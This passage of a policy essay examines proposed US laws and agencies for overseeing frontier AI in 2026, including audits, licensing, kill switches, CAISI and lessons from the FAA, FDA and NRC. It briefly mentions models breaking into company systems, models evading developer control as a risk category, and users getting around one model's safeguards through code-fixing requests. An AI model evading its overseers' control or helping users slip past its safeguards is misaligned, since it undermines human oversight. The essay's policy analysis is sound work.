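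Gathering evidence before writing rules makes much less sense now than it did in 2025, because models have since broken into real companies' systems and a law that starts with a year of study would now leave the main decisions until 2028. But the Energy Department has an advantage for some tests, since its laboratories employ people who already work with secret information about nuclear weapons.

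| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard? | Who checks? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Congress, later, using the test results | The Energy Department, with help from outside evaluators | The law bars release until the developer complies with the programme |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Each developer, with an IVO judging adequacy | Licensed IVOs | A court, if an attorney general asks |
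| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Each developer, above a federal minimum for frameworks | A yearly auditor, plus an IVO for the very largest | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal standard | IVOs | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
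| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | IVOs | The regulator, by withholding approval |

### Could any of them pass?

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees in July, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. The newer proposals are days or weeks old. Democrats will control Congress from January, so the sponsors of the December bills may have better prospects in 2027. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

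In September, Senate negotiators discussed a different bargain, which combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have given developers a duty of care and let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have required developers to take reasonable care. A standard like this lets officials object when a developer's framework is too weak, as well as when the developer breaks it.

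Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, with states free to go further, in a letter published by ARI (2026). By October, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating the Senate bill but appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

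The power to stop a model has the widest support. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Officials can use this power only if they learn of the emergency in time, which depends on audits and inspections that the parties find harder to agree on.

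### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. Both companies want outside evaluation of frontier models, but they disagree about what should happen when an evaluator issues a warning.

In OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluator can't block a release, which is very different from the licensing OpenAI advocated in 2023. The blueprint includes third-party audits, evaluations for severe risks, and a "procurement gate", which would presumably stop the government from buying models that fell short. Losing a contract could hurt a developer, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model to others.

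The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for relying on methods that don't exist yet. It says the plan's obligations have to be met in order, though they are presented as a list, and that the first steps are missing. Evaluation methods must be developed before a law can require their results. The criticism is strong for severe-risk evaluations but much weaker for audits of whether a company kept specific promises.

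Anthropic's framework is patterned on aviation regulation and would let the government block a release. In October the company took a confidential draft bill to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also preempt some state laws.

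Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts", in the words of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The bill's numbers aren't unusual, since California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all use the same ones. But the critics have a fair point about how the bill uses them, because they limit when the government can act, whereas in the state laws they define which risks a developer has to manage. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have nearly the same limit, so the objection applies to that bill too.

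The draft also looks weaker than US aviation rules. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe. Anthropic's draft seems to include an equivalent of grounding but not of prior approval. The company's June framework suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, but the October draft would let developers pay them directly, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

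Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join Finra and pay for it. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC, a government agency, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

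A body like this could hire quickly and pay well, because its money would come from developers and not from Congress. Developers would pay its fees but not choose their examiners, so Larkfield couldn't escape a strict examiner by switching to another. But Finra has thousands of member firms, and none of them is essential to it. With only five or so frontier developers, each might provide a fifth of the budget, and any of them could threaten to stop cooperating. To avoid becoming a trade association that inspects its own members, the body would depend heavily on two features of Finra: compulsory membership and a government agency with the power to overrule it.

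### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In June the president signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review before release. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan welcomed the order as an important step but argued that the country also needed a law.

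In August, five Democratic senators demanded answers about how the reviews were run. They saw the treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI as unpredictable, and the standards for judging national security risks as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The reviews may also be less voluntary than they look. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers currently need a kind of permission, with no published criteria or right of appeal.

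The administration followed the order with a broader voluntary accord on September 29. In early October it announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If they meet that deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before the Illinois audit duty begins.

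The accord has no penalties, so a developer that missed the deadline would break a promise but not a law. The breach would still be conspicuous, because outsiders can find out whether Larkfield has hired an auditor, even though they can't see whether it finished a test. The administration could embarrass a company that hadn't hired one, or stop buying from it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might also object if a company falsely claimed to be following the accord.

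It will be much harder to tell whether the auditors are any good. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a lenient firm, asking it a narrow question and showing it very little. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, but none of the published arrangements has them check whether the company followed its whole safety framework. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September, before the accord, called such voluntary commitments a step forward but warned that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The administration could test that by asking each developer to publish its auditor's name, the questions the auditor will answer, and any access it refuses.

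## Does frontier AI need its own agency?

Several federal bills would let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model. The department's only source of technical advice is a small testing centre with no power to demand anything from a developer. Supporters of a dedicated agency want one more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Frontier AI probably needs an expert public body, but the history of those three agencies suggests that its staff, funding and procedures matter more than whether it is new.

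### The case for one expert body

The idea of a dedicated agency predates ChatGPT. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thought such algorithms differed from most products because buyers can't judge whether they are safe, victims struggle to trace a harm to a responsible person, and some can do grave damage. For these reasons, Tutt expected lawsuits and reputation to correct mistakes too slowly.

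Tutt also argued that one agency could pool talent better than fifty states or ten federal regulators. Pooling talent matters more for frontier AI than for most technologies, because nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time safety evaluation specialists, by Brundage and colleagues' count.

Tutt warned people who thought it was too early for an agency that "too early" could quickly become "too late". The FDA got its power to review drugs before sale only after more than 100 people, most of them children, died in 1937 from an antibacterial drug that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture. That power proved valuable in the early 1960s, when the FDA held up thalidomide for a year because the evidence didn't support the maker's claims. The drug caused severe disabilities in thousands of children worldwide, but only a handful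 in the United States.

These are good examples of acting before harm, but Tutt chose cases where caution was right. Patients also die when a regulator delays a useful drug, though nobody can identify them individually.

Licensing became a mainstream proposal in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as Cheddar reported. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman more cautiously suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, and didn't mention a new agency. The difference matters because a developer that registers only has to tell the government what it is doing, while one that needs a licence has to wait for approval.

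Senators from both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin, supported an agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley then proposed licences that would depend on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. Their 2025 bill would start with a testing programme instead.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which several OpenAI staff co-wrote, proposed the fullest early plan, with two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. A development licence would come earlier, because thieves can steal a model, and its developer can use it internally, before release. There are precedents for regulating this early. American engineers need a special certificate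 to test an experimental aircraft, and laboratories must register with the government before handling the most dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive. The first condition is easier to meet now that models have broken into real companies' systems, but it is still unclear whether other rules are inadequate, because American governments have barely tried compulsory audits.

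Supporters also argue that an agency could keep rules up to date when Congress can't. An agency could do that for a single number, such as the computing threshold for a frontier model, but federal agencies are slow to write rules too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. A frontier AI agency would need a faster procedure for technical standards, perhaps with each standard expiring after two years unless officials renewed it.

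Access to secrets is a better argument for a new agency, but it is a reason for the government to do some of the testing itself, which it could do without one. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a terrorist group is stuck on one step of growing a pathogen. An official with a security clearance could check whether a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, helps with that step. A private auditor might not know to check for it, and Larkfield's own 300-task test might leave it out.

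### Do existing regulators know their sectors better?

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It preferred to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM had made a similar case at the 2023 Senate hearing, favouring rules for particular uses of AI over a new agency.

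This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. Banking regulators know what unfair lending looks like, and the FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI. A new agency would have to learn all of that, and companies would answer to two regulators about the same product.

The argument for relying on existing regulators is much less persuasive for Larkfield's biological weapons test, because none of them is responsible for it. The programme that registers laboratories covers people who possess dangerous pathogens, not a model that explains how to grow them. A general-purpose model also reaches every sector at once, so it makes more sense for one body to find a dangerous flaw before release than for ten regulators to find it separately afterwards.

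Tutt borrowed a related argument from the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who made the case for what became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before the bureau existed, bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked the authority. Frontier AI has a similar problem today, because CAISI, the federal testing centre, is motivated to find out what models can do, but other parts of government have most of the legal power.

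The White House also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress did both, no civilian regulator would clearly be responsible for how companies build frontier models. The White House partly addressed this gap in the framework by asking that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. Those agencies can be good at finding threats, but they aren't used to publishing the reasons for their decisions or hearing appeals.

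It makes sense to leave uses of AI to existing regulators and make one body responsible for catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Tutt wanted a broader agency with final authority over algorithmic safety in every kind of product, but that would be unwieldy now that AI is in nearly everything.

### Would licences protect the largest developers?

AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) describes both praise and disdain for Altman's proposal. Also in 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the market in a few companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power dangerously.

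The economic part of this argument depends on who needs a licence. If a licence cost $10 million in tests and paperwork, it would triple the cost of a university's $5 million model but add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run. A rule limited to the largest models would do little to keep ordinary start-ups out, though it would still burden a newcomer whose first frontier model cost $50 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers, and a government could also charge them a lower fee.

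Open models are a harder problem. Because nobody can recall published weights, an agency that insisted on being able to revoke a licence would in effect ban open frontier models. Researchers and small companies that rely on them would lose out, and Americans could still download weights that a foreign developer had published. Anderljung and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to call a capability dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. An agency that applied this test fairly would approve an open model that was no more dangerous than those already available.

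Critics also suspected OpenAI's motives, since a leading company gains when its rivals need permission to compete. Its later behaviour makes this explanation less convincing. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing a federal law under which evaluators couldn't block a release. When the government restricted one of its models that month, OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". It may only have wanted licences on terms it could influence, but it doesn't seem to think that requiring government permission would reliably give it a commercial advantage.

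### Regulatory capture and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them far more often than from anyone else, so capture rarely requires bribery. A frontier AI agency would be unusually vulnerable to capture because there are only about five frontier developers, and all of them pay much better than the government.

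Tutt conceded that concentrating authority in one agency risks capture, but thought the alternative was more likely to be "incoherence and inaction". The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, warned that an "FDA for AI" could also lead to "check-box certification" and distract officials from enforcing existing laws.

The FAA shows how this can happen at an agency with decades of experience. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the scheme. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees who answered reported undue pressure.

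Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

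The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Even after the second crash, the FAA took three days to ground the aircraft, after China, the European Union and many other governments had already acted.

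The FAA had expertise, legal powers and one clear decision-maker, and it still failed twice. Critics of an AI agency are right to cite this. But the FAA's wider record is very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. The 737 MAX is a poor reason to think aviation would be safer without a regulator.

The better lesson from Boeing is about delegation, because an AI agency would have to delegate too. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verification organisations, which would be more independent than Boeing's employees, though developers would still choose and pay them. The agency would need enough staff to repeat some of their work, as the engineers in Gujarat did with a fifth of the pollution readings. Its own experts should handle the most dangerous questions. If Larkfield strengthened its model after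 the biological weapons test, officials should hear about it directly, because the FAA missed this kind of change.

Anderljung and colleagues list other protections, such as rotating officials between roles and making them wait before taking a job with a company they regulated. Rotation would be difficult in an agency with only two experts on deceptive models. A waiting period is more practical, though each extra month would put off some recruits.

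### What happened when drug companies paid for reviews?

Until 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and the agency was short of reviewers. That year Congress made companies pay fees with their applications, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the GAO. Much of the delay came from the shortage of staff, so an agency doesn't have to be slow.

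Faster reviews don't seem to have made drugs much more dangerous overall. The GAO found that companies withdrew 3.1% of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after, a small difference that changed with the years chosen. More worryingly, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, AI regulators should be able to extend a deadline when they have a specific unanswered question.

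By 2018, drug company fees paid for about 80% of the salaries of the FDA's drug reviewers, according to a 2020 review by Jonathan Darrow and colleagues. This conflict of interest is milder than the one that makes an AI developer's own auditor unreliable, because a drug company can't take its fee to a more lenient FDA and a reviewer doesn't lose income by rejecting a drug. The industry can influence the FDA mainly through the goals they negotiate every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

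If a frontier AI agency charged developers fees, as New York and Illinois already do, Congress should make the fees compulsory and set them by formula. Otherwise, a developer could bargain over the budget of the agency examining it.

### What nuclear licensing costs

Nuclear power is the opponents' best example. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016 to certify a design. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application, which was about 12,000 pages long. The NRC finished certifying the design in early 2023, six years later. By then NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval.

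If an AI agency worked this way, models would be obsolete by the time it approved them. NRC officials probably face lopsided incentives, since the public will blame them for an accident at a reactor they approved but not for a reactor that nobody built. Officials at an AI agency would face the same ones.

American reactors are slow and expensive to build for reasons besides licensing, though. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC took just under four years to license two new reactors, from March 2008 to February 2012. The owners then took more than eleven years to bring the first one into commercial use. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Some of the increase came from safety rules that applied during construction, but much of it came from poor planning, unfinished designs and a contractor's bankruptcy.

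The NRC's safety record is also good. As far as anyone knows, no member of the public has died of radiation from an accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. But so few companies have built reactors that it is hard to say how much safety the country gained for each year of delay.

The right length for a review depends on how likely it is to prevent a disaster. Suppose each month of delay to a new model costs the public $300 million in lost benefits, and a review has a 50% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage. If the probability of such a fault is q, the review is worthwhile when

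0.5 × q × $1 trillion > $300 million × the number of months.

| Length of review | Cost of delay | Smallest risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $300 million | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Ten months, a normal target for a standard new drug | $3 billion | About 1 in 170 |
| 47 months, as for the Vogtle licence | $14.1 billion | About 1 in 35 |

These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats all reviews as equally good, though a longer one should catch more problems. It still shows why two people who agree about AI risk could disagree about licensing. Someone who puts the risk from a typical new model at 1 in 1,000 should support a month-long review but oppose one that takes as long as a drug review.

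A legislature could give the agency 30 days to review a model, but it would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the model is approved automatically, a government could disable the agency by understaffing it, and if the model is refused automatically, the same shortage would stop all new releases. It would be better to approve the model by default but let the agency extend the review once, for a fixed period, by giving written reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

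### Could CAISI do the job?

CAISI already does some of what a new agency would do, but on a tiny scale. It has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including about $5 million from a government technology loan, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Anthropic's revenue passes that amount in about two hours. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

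If an expert costs the government $300,000 a year including overheads, a $15 million annual budget pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, while leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in shares. If the government had to match a package of $1 million, the same budget would pay for 15 people.

Advocates of a larger federal role often assume more capacity than this. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no real market in private assurance yet, so the government should at first do the checking itself. The argument is sound on independence, but METR needed about two and a half people for 11 weeks to study a single question at Anthropic. If five developers each needed ten such studies a year, the government would need about 26 full-time experts for them, not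 counting the staff to test new models or write standards.

CAISI's leadership is as unstable as its funding. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross had been co-managing the centre since about April at the Commerce Secretary's invitation.

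By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In June, Budd, a Republican, had written to Kratsios and Cairncross with concerns about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Some results are too dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't judge a testing body whose work they never see. A developer also can't tell whether officials are holding its model to the same standard as a rival's.

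An administration can treat CAISI this way because no law establishes it. A Commerce Secretary created the centre, and a later one could close it. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The idea also has support on the right. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, asks Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to protect CAISI's mission from "political turnover".

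A statute would help, but it wouldn't guarantee independence. Tutt held up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model and praised it as "remarkably nimble". It had its own statute, its own funding and a director the president couldn't easily fire. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

The FRONTIER Act would give its new office even less protection. The July bill creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions section. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The office would have no general budget or special pay for experts, and it would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing IVOs. Finding an Under Secretary and hiring a few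 lawyers could easily take most of that time. Congress could fix this cheaply by restoring the June draft's $100 million a year and hiring powers, and by moving CAISI's staff into the office.

### Licensing without a law in June 2026

In June the government twice restricted leading models without any statute designed for the purpose.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order setting up a voluntary review of new models for up to 30 days before release |
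| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 25–26 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and OpenAI opens it only to partners whose names it has shared with the government |
| June 26 | The government lets more than 100 trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 |
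| June 30 | The government lifts its restrictions on both Anthropic models |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally after the White House clears it |

The order to Anthropic used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The law firm notes that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

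The two sides explained the directive very differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't explain the national security concern. The company believed the government had learned that users could get around some of Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

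A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities, saying it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government hasn't published its evidence and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The government lifted the controls after a review of its security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

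The government treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 before release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as a first for an American AI company. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI shared the names of possible customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called this voluntary, but it can't have felt entirely free to refuse, because the Commerce Department had ordered a rival's models off the market two weeks earlier.

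CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the US now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Both were criticising the government, but people on either side of the agency debate can cite their point.

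Supporters of an agency argue that the government already decides which models Americans can use, so the only choice left is whether it follows rules. A statute could require the government to state the danger, provide written evidence, meet a deadline and allow appeals. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the narrow problem that Anthropic described probably wouldn't qualify. Supporters can also cite the 13 days as a sign that a technical review can be faster than the NRC's. Even while objecting to the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

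Opponents can reply that June is an example of how officials use such power. On Anthropic's account, the government took a product away from customers over a minor flaw, and a senior official's explanation was partly about trust. An agency with a licensing law would have more power to punish companies it disliked, and courts tend to defer to officials who claim a threat to national security. Opponents can add that existing law was enough to take two models offline within hours, so the government doesn't need a new agency for emergencies.

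The supporters have the better argument about procedure. Export controls are a poor tool here because they are aimed at foreigners. They would be little use against an American using a model to build a weapon. The order took Anthropic's models away from millions of Americans only because the company didn't try to sort its users by nationality. The opponents are right that a statute wouldn't make officials fair, but it would give a company something to cite in court, and Anthropic had very little to cite.

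The events of June also support the argument for one accountable decision-maker. The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic, while two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access to Anthropic's models, while an economic adviser was still arguing for a different approach. A company in Larkfield's position wouldn't know which of these people to persuade, and the public wouldn't know which of them to hold responsible for the decision.

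### A new agency or an office inside a department?

Congress has at least three options: a powerful new independent agency, a powerful agency inside an existing department, or a weak office inside one. People often consider only the first and last. But the FAA is part of the Transportation Department and the FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and both are powerful. The NRC is independent of any department, and it is slower than both.

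| | Office created by a department | Agency with its own statute inside a department | Independent commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CAISI | FAA, FDA | NRC |
| Time to set up | Weeks or months | About a year, less if it takes over existing staff | A year or more |
| Protection from politicians | Very weak | Moderate, since the law fixes its duties and powers but the president can usually replace its head | Stronger on paper, though courts have weakened it |
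| Who makes the decision? | Often unclear | One head | Several commissioners, by vote |
| Main danger | A new administration can ignore or close it | The department's other goals override safety | Slow decisions, and deadlock between members |

The second option looks best for frontier AI. It could start quickly with CAISI's staff, and one person would be responsible for each decision. A five-member commission would be harder for a president to control, but having to vote would make it too slow in an emergency involving a dangerous model. Congress could have a separate panel hear appeals, which would provide some of a commission's independence without slowing the first decision.

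Which department houses the agency matters a great deal. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FAA had a similar double mission until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and it wants American AI companies to sell more abroad. If Congress puts the agency there, it should make safety the agency's only mission and give the agency a budget that the Secretary can't redirect.

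The agency's head should need Senate confirmation and serve a fixed term. Even if the president could end the term early, publicly firing the head would be politically harder than quietly moving three officials to another building. The agency should also have to publish its test methods and the reasons for each restriction, with dangerous details removed. If it had ordered Larkfield to withdraw its model, the company could have used this information to check whether officials had run the 120 missing tasks, and a rival could have seen how to avoid the same order.
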